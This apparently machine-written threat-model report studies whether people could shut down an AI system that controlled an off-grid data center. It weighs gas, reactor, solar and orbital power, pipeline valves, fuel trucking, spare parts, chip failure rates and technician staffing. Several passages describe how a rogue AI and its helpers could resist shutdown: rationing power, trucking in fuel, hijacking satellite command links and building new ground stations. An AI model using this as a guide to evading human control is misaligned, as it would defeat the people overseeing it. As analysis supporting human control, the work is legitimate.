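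In October, more than 4,000 people were working at the Project Jupiter site, but builders had not started on the power plant, according to KRWG's *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues* (2026). New modelling requested by the state had just predicted pollutant concentrations twice as high as before. Oracle responded with a redesign that it said would cut emissions by about 35%. On 3 November the state and the developers asked to cancel a hearing due to start on 7 December, because the state needed more time to review the changes. KRWG's *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter* (2026) reported that the state could not say how long the review would take. Governor-elect Deb Haaland, who takes office in the new year, has said she will pause large data center development on her first day.

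Oracle has proposed buying electricity from the local utility for late-stage construction, testing and emergency backup, according to Asianet Newsable's *BE Stock Adds 3% After Oracle Signals Project Jupiter 'Moving Quickly'*. If the deal goes through, the site will have a second power supply, partly because of delays to its off-grid plant.

### Fuel for one gigawatt

Holbrook and colleagues report that the pipeline company Energy Transfer has contracted to deliver 150 million cubic feet of gas a day to a planned Texas campus, enough to run about 750 MW of engines. At the same rate, a 1 GW plant would need

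150 million × 1,000 ÷ 750 = 200 million cubic feet a day.

If people closed the pipeline and an AI system's helpers tried to replace its supply with liquefied natural gas delivered by road, the plant would need about 250 tankers a day, or one about every six minutes around the clock. Liquefying gas shrinks it about 600-fold, so a day's supply would be roughly 333,000 cubic feet of liquid, or 2.5 million US gallons, and a road tanker carries around 10,000 gallons.

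Oracle already trucks gas to data centers on a smaller scale, though the gas is compressed rather than liquefied. Trucks have supplied a site near Salt Lake City for more than a year and have also delivered to the Shackelford campus, according to 鲍's *为交付算力，甲骨文用卡车运天然气为数据中心供电*, a Chinese-language summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Oracle is considering the same for Jupiter. Holbrook estimates that one truckload would supply 100 MW there for about 40 minutes. At that rate, 100 MW would require about 36 truckloads a day, and a gigawatt about 360.

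Paying for trucked gas would be much easier than finding the hundreds of trucks, drivers and loading points needed to deliver it. An analyst quoted in the same article says trucked gas costs about four times the price at a major pipeline hub. At Enverus's forecast hub price for 2027, $3.25 per million British thermal units, trucked gas for 1 GW would cost around $1 billion a year. Thomas estimates that the data center would earn $10–12 billion a year. Police could also stop the whole convoy by blocking a road.

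A large store of gas on the site would keep a data center running longer than trucks would. BIC Magazine's *FERC approves Sabine Pass LNG expansion, four other natural gas projects* describes a planned storage plant in Virginia that would hold 1.1 million dekatherms of gas (about 1.1 billion cubic feet) in liquefied form. That could run a 1 GW data center for about five and a half days. Refilling the store would take 110 days at the plant's rate of 10,000 dekatherms a day. To last 60 days, a 1 GW site would need about eleven such stores, all visible from above. Batteries hold far less energy. Those planned for Meta's 350 MW plant in Bowling Green, Ohio, could supply the plant's full output for just under two hours.

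These figures assume that the AI system keeps every chip running. If it cut its power use to a tenth, the Virginia-sized store would last about 55 days, and 25 tankers of liquefied gas a day would replace the pipeline. Closing the pipeline would therefore quickly force a well-prepared AI system to run fewer chips, but might take weeks to stop it. People would still have to block the road to keep tankers out and go into the building.

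### Engines, spare parts and mechanics

Spare parts and repairs take much longer to matter. Holbrook and colleagues give an example from the manufacturer Caterpillar, whose gas engines need a "top-end" overhaul, mainly of the cylinder heads and surrounding parts, every 20,000 running hours and a major overhaul at 80,000. An engine that runs for 8,000 hours a year needs its first top-end overhaul after two and a half years and its major overhaul after ten.

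A site with 500 engines would average

500 × 8,000 ÷ 20,000 = 200 overhauls a year,

or about four a week. One in four would be a major overhaul. With engines of the size at Shackelford County, 500 would supply about 2.1 GW, so a 1 GW site would have roughly half as much work.

Suppose people stop overhauling the engines, and each engine shuts down on the day its next overhaul is due. If the due dates are evenly spread and the site has a tenth more capacity than it needs, it starts with about 45 spare engines. It loses that many in about 12 weeks and half of all its engines in 15 months. A brand-new plant would lose none for two and a half years and then nearly all of them at about the same time. These times are rough lower limits, because real engines can run past their due dates at a growing risk of failure.

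Withholding labour alone might achieve little. If each overhaul took three mechanics two weeks (an assumption), about 26 full-time mechanics could service all 500 engines. An AI system with money might find 26 people willing to do the work, but it could not so easily replace the factories that make cylinder heads. Withholding spare parts would therefore be more effective, unless the site had stocked up in advance.

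Fuel cells also depend on outside workers and materials. Bloom Energy, which makes the ones planned for Jupiter, does most of the installation and maintenance for its customers with staff it trains itself. Its cells contain scandium, a metal it relies on China to supply, according to KRWG. Environmental groups claim the cells wear out sooner than Bloom says. If they are right, an AI system would also need replacements sooner.

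### Load swings

During training, thousands of GPUs speed up and slow down together, which makes the site's power demand swing. The public grid is large enough to absorb these swings easily, but an off-grid plant has to handle them alone. At Colossus 1, demand jumped by 10 to 20 MW several times a second. Swings like these can cause vibrations that wear out a turbine's shaft. xAI installed 150 MW of batteries to smooth the swings.

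A grid also helps a data center survive a short circuit. Breakers trip when a fault makes the current surge, and engines and turbines can briefly supply five to ten times their normal current. Batteries and fuel cells can supply only about 1.2 to 2 times theirs, so breakers on a site that relies on them may fail to trip. Fuel-cell sites also need supercapacitors, which store and release energy very quickly, to follow sudden changes in load. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that Jupiter would need about 1.6 GW of supercapacitors, and the largest precedent they cite is 58 MW.

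Dependence on batteries makes an off-grid plant more fragile than its size suggests. People might be able to stop the plant by disabling the batteries, without touching the gas supply. But an AI system that controlled the data center could make the plant less dependent on batteries by scheduling steadier work on its chips, which would reduce the swings in power demand.

People also have to run the plant every day, monitor it remotely and fix it when something breaks. The staff may still be small. The Texas Tribune estimated that running the whole Abilene campus would take about 100 people, while Oracle representatives spoke of 1,000 permanent jobs. The power plant's workers often do not report to the AI company. VoltaGrid, for example, operates the generators itself and sells the electricity under long contracts that guarantee capacity and uptime. An executive at the equipment maker Schneider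 Electric told Latitude Media that he doesn't see most major data center companies wanting to own and operate power systems.

### Permits, courts and the arrival of the grid

Several obstacles are slowing the move to on-site power, though not all of them help people keep control. Air permits have caused some of the longest delays. In September 2026, Governor Abbott told Texas agencies to stop issuing permits for data center projects, and they resumed normal reviews on 16 November. Within days the state had approved about 5 GW of new on-site gas plants, bringing the permitted total to about 26 GW, according to Cleanview. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has promised to pause all data center permits, but she says she cannot stop data centers that already have them. Cleanview expects Texas to approve another 4 to 8 GW before she takes office on 19 January.

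Permits give officials leverage only until they are issued, and a permit is weak evidence that a plant will be built. Holbrook and colleagues found that a proposed 560 MW fuel-cell plant in Texas was authorized within 26 days for a $900 fee. Court action has so far had less effect than pipeline delays. New Mexico's Supreme Court held up Jupiter's permit for less than four weeks, while the pipeline has slipped by nearly six months.

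Many developers intend to use on-site plants as their main supply only until they can connect to the grid. Vantage Data Centers has run a site in Virginia entirely on its own turbines since September 2025 and plans to connect it to the grid eventually, according to Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*. Meta's 366 MW gas plant in El Paso will serve only its data center for the first five years, after which the local utility will probably seek to connect it to the grid. Amazon's cloud business told Latitude Media it wants to "get back to being grid-tied".

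Connecting these sites to the grid later may make them harder to shut down. If the developer keeps the generators as backup, a site that people could have stopped by closing one pipeline gains a second full power supply. Control improves only if the developer removes the generators, as may happen with some trailer-mounted ones. Other plants are meant to stay off-grid permanently. Chevron has a 20-year contract to supply Microsoft with 2.67 GW of gas power in West Texas from 2028, with no connection to the ERCOT grid.

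Texas also applies its 30-minute limit to existing power plants that supply a data center directly. Holbrook and colleagues report that, in the two arrangements Texas had approved by May 2026, the plant must return its full output to the grid within 30 minutes, while the data center reduces its consumption or switches to backup. One arrangement pairs a 1,099 MW gas plant with a 760 MW data center in Freestone County. Wilden (2026) writes in *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm* that the July order in the Crusoe case could become a template for other large sites with on-site power.

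However, the limit protects only the supply from existing plants, so a developer who builds a new off-grid plant avoids it. Thomas suggests that SB6 may also have encouraged on-site generation.

### Who holds the off-switch

The grid operator cannot cut power to an off-grid data center, but the gas supplier can cut off its fuel. Texas developers increasingly build the last stretch of pipeline themselves, as Crusoe did for its plant at Abilene, so a valve beside the data center may belong to the company that people are trying to stop. The useful valve is upstream, where the private pipe leaves the supplier's line.

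If the pipe serves only the data center, closing that valve affects no one else, so people could keep it shut far longer than they could black out a town. Unless the site has stored fuel, the engines would stop soon after using up the gas left in the pipe. Bringing in fuel by truck instead would be slow and conspicuous, so a gas cutoff at an ordinary off-grid site probably passes the three-times test. But SB6 and the 30-minute rule cover electricity, and neither gives officials the authority to order a gas company to close a valve. Officials would need another source of authority, or would have to persuade the company to act.

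The company that runs the generators can also shut them down. If it is an outside supplier such as VoltaGrid, its staff could do this without the AI company's consent, a check that a grid-supplied site does not have. If the same company owns the data center, the plant and the last stretch of pipe, people outside it can stop the generators only by closing the gas valve upstream of that pipe or by entering the site.

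If a data center's gas plant and grid connection can each power the whole site, the utility and the gas supplier would both have to cut supply to shut it down from outside. If only the utility did so, the gas plant would keep every chip running.

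## Nuclear, solar and orbital power

People can stop a gas-powered data center by closing a valve on its fuel supply. They can't stop nuclear or solar power this way, because a reactor holds months or years of fuel in its core and solar panels need none. Solar-powered satellites are also out of reach of police and technicians. Solar with batteries is the most likely of these sources to weaken human control before 2030, since developers can already buy the parts. Reactors wired directly to data centers will probably stay small until the 2030s, and so will data centers in orbit.

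### How long a reactor can run

A conventional US reactor produces about 1,000 MW of electricity. Its operators shut it down every 18 to 24 months to replace about a third of its fuel. If people stopped fuel deliveries at a random moment, a reactor on an 18-month cycle would have an average of nine months left before its next refueling.

Small modular reactors (SMRs) produce up to about 300 MW each, and companies plan to make most of their parts in factories. How often they need refuelling depends on the design. X-energy's 80 MW Xe-100 takes in fresh balls of fuel while it runs, so it never stops to refuel but needs regular deliveries or a stockpile. Microreactors, which produce up to about 20 MW, should run longest on one load. Radiant aims for five years with its Kaleidos reactor, and Westinghouse for at least eight with its eVinci. Nobody has yet tested those intervals. Seven new US microreactor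 designs reached criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, in 2026, but Freedom Bunker's *Seven Down, Three To Go* (2026) describes these as physics tests and says sustained power is still to come.

An AI system would find reactor fuel much harder to replace than gas. The isotope that sustains the reaction makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium. Conventional reactors need fuel enriched to as much as 5%, and many new designs need up to 20%, which very few plants in the world can supply. But a fuel embargo works so slowly that the AI system wouldn't need to replace the fuel. Its helpers might bring in gas generators within nine months, and the embargo would then fail the three-times test. It would almost certainly fail against a microreactor with five years of fuel.

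Withdrawing the staff works much faster. Licensed operators run a conventional plant's control room around the clock, and they can stop the chain reaction within seconds by dropping control rods into the core. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US commercial reactors, also requires at least ten armed guards on duty. Those guards could side with an AI system's helpers and delay police, but they could also refuse to do so.

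Conventional reactors normally rely on grid power for cooling. Just after shutdown, the core still gives off about 6% of its full-power heat, and pumps must keep water moving through it. Diesel generators can run the pumps as a backup, but most US reactors shut down if they lose the grid, so cutting off the grid around a conventional reactor would usually stop the reactor too. Many small modular reactors and microreactors would shed the leftover heat without pumps, which removes one obstacle to running them off-grid.

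### Nuclear deals that use the public grid

Most of the AI companies' nuclear deals are for electricity delivered through the public grid. The local utility can disconnect a data center while the reactor keeps supplying other customers, so these deals do not make data centers harder to shut down.

Three closed US reactors are due to restart, according to Tom's Hardware's *US restarts three shut-down nuclear reactors to feed AI data centers*. Palisades in Michigan is furthest along, although its owner originally aimed to restart it by the end of 2025. Microsoft will be the main customer of the Crane plant at Three Mile Island. World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* (2026) reports that federal regulators let Crane's owner, Constellation, transfer 760 MW of grid connection rights from another plant. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) finished its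 environmental review in September, but as of October it had not given Constellation permission to load fuel.

Google is paying for upgrades, called uprates, that raise the output of 11 of Constellation's existing reactors (The Vanguard USA's *Google backs 890 MW nuclear uprates, DOE offers Vistra $4.2B* gives the schedule). Meta's deals include new reactors from the developers Oklo and TerraPower. Oklo's reactors would sell power into the regional market run by PJM, according to POWER Magazine's *Meta Locks In Up to 6.6 GW of Nuclear Power*. Amazon has a right to buy power from Cascade, a planned plant in Washington state with up to 12 Xe-100 reactors. Voltgrid News' *Energy Northwest Cascade SMR* (2026) reported at the end of November that the NRC had received no permit application for the plant.

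The table also includes two projects that would connect reactors directly to data centers.

| Project | Buyer | Capacity | Connection | Status in late 2026 | Planned start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palisades | None named | 800 MW | Grid | Began loading fuel in August | March 2027 |
| Crane | Microsoft | 835 MW | Grid | Environmental review complete | 2027 |
| Duane Arnold | Google | 615 MW | Grid | Restart in preparation | 2029 |
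| Constellation uprates | Google | 890 MW | Grid | Deal signed in October | 2028–2032 |
| Oklo, Ohio | Meta | Up to 1,200 MW | Grid | In development | From 2030 |
| TerraPower | Meta | Up to 2,800 MW | Grid | In development | Early 2030s |
| Cascade | Amazon | 320–960 MW | Probably grid | No permit application | 2030s |
| Aalo-X, Idaho | Crusoe | 10 MW | Direct | Under construction | 2027 |
| Aalo Pods | Crusoe | 50 MW each | Direct | Planned | By end of 2029 |

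Amazon's data center beside the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania originally took power directly from the plant. Federal regulators blocked an expansion of that arrangement in 2024, and in June 2025 Amazon and the plant's owner, Talen, announced a 1.9 GW deal to deliver power through the grid instead.

### Reactors wired directly to data centers

Aalo Atomics, a reactor company, and Crusoe, the data center developer, have the clearest plan for a direct connection. Crusoe (2026) said in its July statement that Aalo would power one of Crusoe's modular data centers in 2027 as a proof of concept. The site is Idaho National Laboratory, where Aalo brought a test reactor to criticality on 4 July. That reactor produces almost no power. The data center's power will come from the 10 MW Aalo-X, which Aalo is building next to the test reactor.

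Ten megawatts would run about 70 racks, or roughly 5,000 GPUs, after allowing for cooling and other overheads. The commercial version, the Aalo Pod, would connect five 10 MW reactors to a shared turbine, so a 1 GW data center would need 20 Pods, or 100 reactors. Aalo's plans matter for human control because the company intends to test Aalo-X both connected to the grid and "islanded" (running without it), and markets the Pod for independent operation. POWER Magazine's *Aalo, Crusoe Plan 2027 INL Demonstration* (2026) reports that Aalo expects to deliver future Pods within 12 months of an order. That depends on Aalo-X working, a factory that can build at scale, approvals and fuel.

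Crusoe is also due to be an early customer of Blue Energy, which plans to start with gas at the Port of Victoria in Texas and switch to SMRs as they become ready. If the gas plant stayed as backup, the site would have two sources of power, and the reactors could run for months after people closed the gas pipeline.

Other companies are still testing much smaller reactors. Antares brought one to criticality in June, then took it apart to make way for a successor, which it plans to run at full electrical power for six months in 2027. Radiant's 1 MW Kaleidos was in its final government review in November. Radiant plans to fuel it, start it up and run it for the equivalent of 60 days at full power.

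At a February 2026 panel, Rob Gramlich of the consultancy Grid Strategies said he did not expect meaningful new nuclear capacity before about 2033, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nuclear Power a Distant Solution to Data Center Needs* (2026). Another panelist, Steve Haro, put commercial small modular reactors more than five to ten years away, partly because nobody had permitted one in a practical commercial setting in the United States. His point about permits is now outdated, because X-energy had a reactor permit by November, as Young (2026) reports in *Is nuclear finally moving faster?*, though costs remain high. Gramlich's date still looks reasonable for gigawatts of capacity, but Crusoe's schedule could put a few tens of megawatts of directly wired reactors into service by 2030 if there are no delays.

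If an AI system controlled a site with its own off-grid microreactors, no outside supplier could cut its power quickly. The site would have no grid connection or gas pipeline to shut off, and stopping fuel deliveries would take years to have an effect. People would have to get the operators to shut the reactors down, or enter the site and open the breakers. Either would work within hours if the operators cooperated or police could get past any guards.

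### Reactors without staff on site

The NRC has proposed rules, called Part 57, that may reduce the number of people who operate and inspect microreactors and other reactors with similar risks. The rules could let one licensed operator oversee a fleet of reactors and open the way to remote and autonomous operation, according to Power Magazine. PolicyRisk's *Government Eases Rules for Building Tiny Nuclear Power Plants* reports that they would also allow fewer full-time resident inspectors. In a press release, the NRC projected that licensing could take 6 to 12 months and said companies could seek approval for whole fleets of identical reactors. The final terms may differ, since the public had until 15 June 2026 to comment and the NRC specifically asked about remote and autonomous operation.

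A separate rule, Part 53, is already final. It creates a category for plants that can meet safety standards without human action during an accident. The law firm Perkins Coie explains that these plants can use "generally licensed" operators instead of operators the NRC licenses individually.

Remote operation could make a fleet easier to shut down while people control it, because one operator could stop every reactor from a single room. But if an AI system took over the communication link, people would have to travel to each reactor to shut it down, and no staff would be there to refuse the AI's instructions. Reactors that cool themselves might make officials more willing to intervene, because police would have less reason to fear that cutting the power or damaging equipment could cause a meltdown.

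### Solar with batteries

Solar panels produce direct current, which inverters convert into the alternating current that most data centers take in. The most relevant working example is a data center in Sparks, Nevada, which Crusoe and Redwood Materials have run since June 2025 on 12 MW of solar panels and 63 MWh of used electric-car batteries. Holbrook and colleagues report that power was available 99.2% of the time over seven months, which implies about 41 hours of outages. The site has the public grid as backup, so this is not a test of running off-grid.

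Sparks is also tiny. If its panels average a quarter of their maximum output, they can supply about 3 MW around the clock. At the same ratio, a 1 GW data center would need at least 4 GW of panels, covering roughly 100 square kilometres. A 14-hour winter night would use

1 GW × 14 hours = 14 GWh,

which is more than 200 times the storage at Sparks. Cloudy weeks would require still more panels and batteries. But storage on this scale is no longer unusual for the industry. Crusoe has a single agreement with Form Energy for 12 GWh of iron-air batteries.

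Short circuits are harder to handle off-grid because inverters supply only a small surge of current, which may not trip the breakers. Holbrook and colleagues say a solar-powered site would need grid-forming inverters, which set the voltage and frequency themselves, and synchronous condensers, heavy spinning machines that provide the surge. Both add cost but need no fuel.

A solar farm has no fuel supply to cut off, so people would have to attack the equipment or withhold spare parts. Withholding parts would take many years to work, since panels lose only about half a percent of their output a year and inverters often last more than a decade. Cutting the cables between the panels and the data center would work much faster, because the batteries would run down in about a day at most unless the AI system reduced its power use. A solar farm that size is impossible to hide and very hard to guard,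 so cutting the cables would probably pass the three-times test as long as police could keep repair crews away.

Before 2030, solar could matter most as an addition to a gas-powered site. If people closed the gas valve, about 400 MW of panels and 1.4 GWh of batteries could keep a tenth of a 1 GW data center running. That would be too little power for most large training runs, but it might let an AI system keep running on 50,000 GPUs indefinitely. Google and others are already installing renewables and batteries at very large scale, though Holbrook and colleagues say these sites remain connected to the grid.

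### Data centers in orbit

On 25 November 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) authorised SpaceX to launch up to one million satellites as a network of orbital data centers called Starmind. Each satellite would have solar arrays that generate up to 250 kW and radiators that release heat into space. Each would carry 120 kW of computing equipment, about the same as one Nvidia rack, according to Tom's Hardware's *FCC approves Elon Musk’s 1-million-satellite 'Starmind' orbital data center plan*. A gigawatt of computing would therefore take about 8,300 satellites. A million satellites would carry 120 GW, around six times the combined capacity of the sites on Epoch AI's list.

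Companies have so far flown much smaller systems. The startup Starcloud operated a GPU in orbit in late 2025. China put a computing satellite into orbit in September 2026, and Google launched a test satellite the next month with four of its own AI chips and 1,000 watts of solar power. Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, has applied for FCC approval of its own orbital data centers and was still waiting in November.

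Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, has promised a first launch in the last quarter of 2027 and faster growth in 2028, but the FCC requires only one working satellite by 25 November 2033 for SpaceX to keep its authorisation, according to New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*. Engineers still have to show that the chips can withstand radiation and that the satellites can survive extreme temperatures and debris. Even if SpaceX had 1,000 satellites working by the end of 2029, they would carry only 120 MW of computing equipment. Orbital data centers could therefore become a serious obstacle to human control in the 2030s, but probably not before.

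People on the ground would still control launches. Assuming each of SpaceX's Starship rockets carried 50 satellites and each satellite lasted five years, maintaining a gigawatt in orbit would take about 33 launches a year. Nobody can hide a launch, and very few organisations have rockets that large. A ban on launching AI satellites would do people little harm, so they could keep it up for years. If the satellites' ages were evenly spread, the network would lose a fifth of its capacity in the first year but take five years to disappear. A newly launched network might lose almost nothing for several years.

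Cutting communications would work much faster. Starmind's satellites would send their data to Earth through Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet network, according to The Straits Times' *US clears SpaceX to launch up to one million orbital data centre*. SpaceX could isolate an AI system on the satellites by refusing to carry the traffic, much as cutting the network cables isolates one on the ground.

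The system's helpers would then try to restore contact. The FCC licence provides for backup radio links, and some competing networks plan to communicate directly with the ground by laser. A helper with suitable equipment might set up a new ground station within weeks. People would have to find and close each new station for as long as the satellites kept running, which could be years.

The operator can also steer its satellites into the atmosphere to burn up, as long as it still controls them. If an AI system has taken over the command link, destroying the satellites with missiles is a last resort. Debris from a satellite at 500 kilometres would mostly fall out of orbit within years, but at 1,000 kilometres, near the top of Starmind's range, it could stay in orbit for centuries. Destroying thousands of satellites there could wreck the weather, navigation and communications satellites that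 people depend on, so governments might leave the AI system running instead.

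## Keeping installed chips running

An AI system with its own electricity supply would still depend on hardware that breaks. People could stop new chips from reaching it, or withhold the technicians and spare parts that keep its existing chips working. At the lowest measured failure rates, a data center with technicians but no new chips would have about 85% of its chips after five years. Without technicians, it might lose half its servers in one to five years, and a failed pump or switch could idle many more working chips.

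### How often chips fail

A widely repeated estimate of chip failure comes from Meta's training of its Llama 3 model in 2024. The run used 16,384 Nvidia H100 GPUs and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, according to Data Center Dynamics. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of them, and faults in the GPUs' memory caused another 72. TrendForce describes a report that turned these figures into a failure rate of about 9% a year:

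(148 + 72) ÷ 16,384 × 365 ÷ 54 = 9%.

That calculation counts every interruption as a dead chip, but a chip can interrupt a job and then work normally after a restart.

Meta has since published figures for a larger job. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers on about 32,000 GPUs. The Llama 3 rate was about 3.8, assuming eight GPUs per server. Faults in the GPUs and their memory caused 214 of the 678 interruptions in the newer job, or 31.6%, which gives

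2.3 × 0.316 × 365 ÷ 8,000 = 3.3% of GPUs a year.

Even this estimate may be too high, because one faulty machine can interrupt a job many times. Meta traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven servers. But the estimate may also be too low for bigger clusters. Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, nearly three times as many failures per server. If the causes were the same, the chip failure rate would be back at about 9%.

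The longest detailed record comes from Titan, a US supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019 with 18,688 GPUs. *SSH-Net* (2026), a statistical study of its failures, covers 19,319 GPUs. For 3,093 of these, the first failure was a memory error, and for 1,127 it was a lost connection to the rest of the computer. Both faults can lead to replacement, according to *Applied Statistics in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Together, these first failures also come to roughly 3.3% of the GPUs a year over nearly seven years, though Titan's chips were much older designs.

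*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes that 30% of chips are lost each year, because Titan's GPUs lasted an average of about 2.8 years before failing. At that rate, around nine in ten of Titan's GPUs would have failed before it closed, but fewer than a quarter did. The 2.8-year average probably covers only the GPUs that failed.

BGR's *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans* repeats another pessimistic claim, that heavily used GPUs last one to three years. Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* traces this claim to an anonymous Google architect quoted in an investor's tweet. He points out that over 95% of the GPUs in the coolest part of Titan survived three years, and that Google claims to have eight-year-old AI chips running at full use. Microsoft's cloud business kept several GPU models in service for seven to nine years, according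 to ornncompute's *On GPU Depreciation*. Owners often retire chips because newer ones do more work per watt, which would matter less to an AI system that couldn't get newer ones. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) describes a cluster of 128 second-hand V100 GPUs, a 2017 model, that cost $32,000 including supporting hardware and can run a 70-billion-parameter language model.

### How many chips would remain

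If a fixed share of the working chips fails each year and nobody replaces them, the share still working after *t* years is (1 − annual failure rate)^*t*.

| Annual loss | Basis | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years | Half gone after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3% | Salpekar and colleagues; Titan | 90% | 85% | 71% | 21 years |
| 9% | Llama 3, from TrendForce | 75% | 62% | 39% | 7 years |
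| 30% | *GATE* | 34% | 17% | 3% | 2 years |

The 3.3% row is the best supported, but its ten-year figure goes beyond the evidence because few GPUs have run for longer than nine years, and old chips may fail faster than young ones. Heat also affects how long GPUs last. In the coolest part of the Titan supercomputer, over 90% of GPUs in the best positions were still working after six years, compared with a little over 60% of those in the worst positions.

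Better software could let the remaining chips do more work. If 3.3% of chips were lost each year, an AI system could keep its output steady by making its software 3.4% more efficient each year. If 9% were lost, the software would need to improve by about 10% a year. If efficiency instead improved by 50% a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, then after five years at the 3.3% loss rate, the surviving 85% of the chips would do more than six times as much work as the full stock did at the start. Finding those improvements would itself take computing power, and they might become harder to find. Even so, chip failures alone would weaken the system very slowly.

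### Servers without repairs

All these rates hold only if technicians repair everything around the chips. Without technicians, a failed disk or network card could put a whole server out of service, even if its eight GPUs still worked.

Meta attributed 78% of the interruptions in its 32,000-GPU job to hardware, which is about 655 a year for every 1,000 servers. If each one permanently disabled a server, and the faults struck at random, the share left after a year would be

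e^(−0.655) = 52%.

But many hardware faults clear after a restart, which an AI system could order itself. If we assume that only one fault in five needs a person to repair it, losing the same number of servers would take five years. IBM's experience fits this range. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month, with many of the faults requiring repair by the manufacturer. If those percentages refer to servers, and nobody repaired the servers, half would fail in 14 to 34 months.

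Restarts fix many GPU faults. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, studied 1,168 GPUs at the University of Illinois over 855 days. They logged more than 63,000 errors on the 848 older-generation GPUs, but the most common kinds generally required a reset or restart rather than a new chip. Only six of those GPUs had memory errors that the hardware could detect but not correct. The cluster ran at only about half load, so busier chips might be less reliable.

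Other faults need a software change. *From ASIC to Fleet* (2026) reports that two software and compatibility problems accounted for about 60% of repairs to a network card that Meta designed. Engineers fixed each problem within 6 to 10 weeks by updating firmware, the software built into a device. A capable AI system might well do this remotely.

It could also stop using its worst machines. *AIReSim* (2026), which describes a simulator for planning spare servers, cites studies in which recurring faults were far more common than random ones. *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) says that a machine that has failed once is more likely to fail again, even after repair. An unattended data center might therefore lose its weakest servers quickly and the rest more slowly.

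Faults that give no warning are harder to deal with. A damaged chip can keep running while producing wrong numbers, which engineers call silent data corruption. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), Google estimated that this happened every week or two while it trained its Gemini models. Meta's investigations of such errors took several hours to several days. In one case, engineers found the faulty server by working out which machine held the corrupted part of the model. Meta also built a tool that runs identical training on its servers and compares the results. An AI system could run such comparisons too, but it would be relying on the hardware it was checking.

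### Pumps, switches and cables

Some parts of a data center support hundreds or thousands of chips. According to *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026), the standard Nvidia rack holds 72 GPUs in 18 trays, connected by nine trays of switches. Several racks may share one unit that pumps and cools their liquid. *Job Class Thermal Intent Aware Liquid Cooling Allocation for AI Data Centers* (2026) models a group of six. If those were standard Nvidia racks, losing the unit would stop 432 working GPUs within minutes.

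Cooling caused only 2 of the 678 interruptions at Meta, but technicians were looking after the pumps. Meta's list has no separate category for power supplies. The list doesn't show how long pumps or power supplies would last without maintenance, so the following numbers are invented. If 20% of pumps failed each year and each group of racks depended on one pump, only 33% of the groups would still have cooling after five years. With 85% of the chips in those groups working, the site would have 28% of its original computing power. A second pump for each group, able to carry the full load alone, would raise that to 46%.

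Spare equipment therefore matters a lot, and operators already build plenty of it into their networks. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (2026) describes a design that automatically routes data around broken connections. Its operators can largely ignore failed links between switches and repair them at low priority. Repairs can even cause problems, because a technician fixing one cable often disturbs the cables next to it.

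Measured failure rates for network links are low. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites figures from Alibaba, where 0.057% of the links between servers and their rack switches fail each month, or about 0.7% a year. About 0.6% of the rack switches crash or have a critical error each year. Many links use plug-in optical transceivers, which turn electrical signals into light. Dust can interrupt them, but technicians can clean or swap them. Newer designs build the optics into the same package as the chip, so technicians can't replace them separately. *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter* (2026) says such designs can include spare light sources that take over automatically. These spares would make an unattended network last longer.

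Failures affect training much more than inference. In ordinary large-scale training, every GPU must work at the same time, so one failure stops them all. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a conventional system with 100,000 GPUs would spend 10 of every 18 minutes recovering from failures, leaving 44% of its time for useful work. They raised that to 80% by splitting the job among groups of GPUs that can keep working when another group fails. During inference, copies of a finished model run separately, so the failure of one does not stop the others. An unattended AI system would probably lose the ability to train a large successor years before it lost the ability to run.

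### What technicians do and how many a site needs

Technicians replace servers, switches, backup batteries and generators, and maintain the cooling equipment. Much of the daily work is simpler, such as pushing loose parts back into place, swapping cables, cleaning the ends of optical fibers and turning unresponsive servers off and on. Microsoft Research says a repair can take from many hours to days.

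Large sites employ hundreds of people. Information Age's *Meta's robots threaten data centre jobs* cites an analysis by Data Centre Geeks, which found that AI data centers usually have 15 to 300 workers. The largest and most efficient sites had one permanent job for every $33 million invested. At that ratio, a $30 billion, 1 GW site would have about 900. Meta expects 1,000 permanent jobs at its $50 billion Hyperion site in Louisiana, and the developers of a planned site in Queensland claim 1,400. These totals can include guards, cleaners and office staff, and developers have a reason to promise many jobs.

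The number needed just to repair servers could be much smaller. A 1 GW site has about 500,000 GPUs, equivalent to 62,500 eight-GPU servers. At Meta's rates, it would have about 112 hardware interruptions a day. If each took a technician two hours to fix, about 40 full-time technicians could handle them. This leaves out work on pumps and power equipment, as well as planned replacements. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* includes such work and gives an estimate of 323 to 349 servicing operations per megawatt a year. For a gigawatt, that would be about 900 operations a day, which would take about 315 technicians at two hours per operation. The estimate is for satellites that robots would service, so it is only a rough guide to work on the ground.

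### Robots in data centers

Software already does much of the diagnosis, but someone still has to go to the rack to make repairs. When Meta deliberately caused about 1,500 failures, its diagnostic tool identified the right server in 97.8% of them. *First Demonstration of Multi-Agent LLM System for Million-Scale Optical Link Management* (2026) describes AI agents that diagnose faults in a network with several million transceivers.

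Robots in regular use at data centers mostly do inspections. Jacobs describes in *Data centers are turning to $200,000 robot dogs to guard the facilities* how Novva Data Centers uses four-legged Spot robots at its Utah site to look for overheating equipment and report problems to staff. Other sites use similar robots to patrol their fences.

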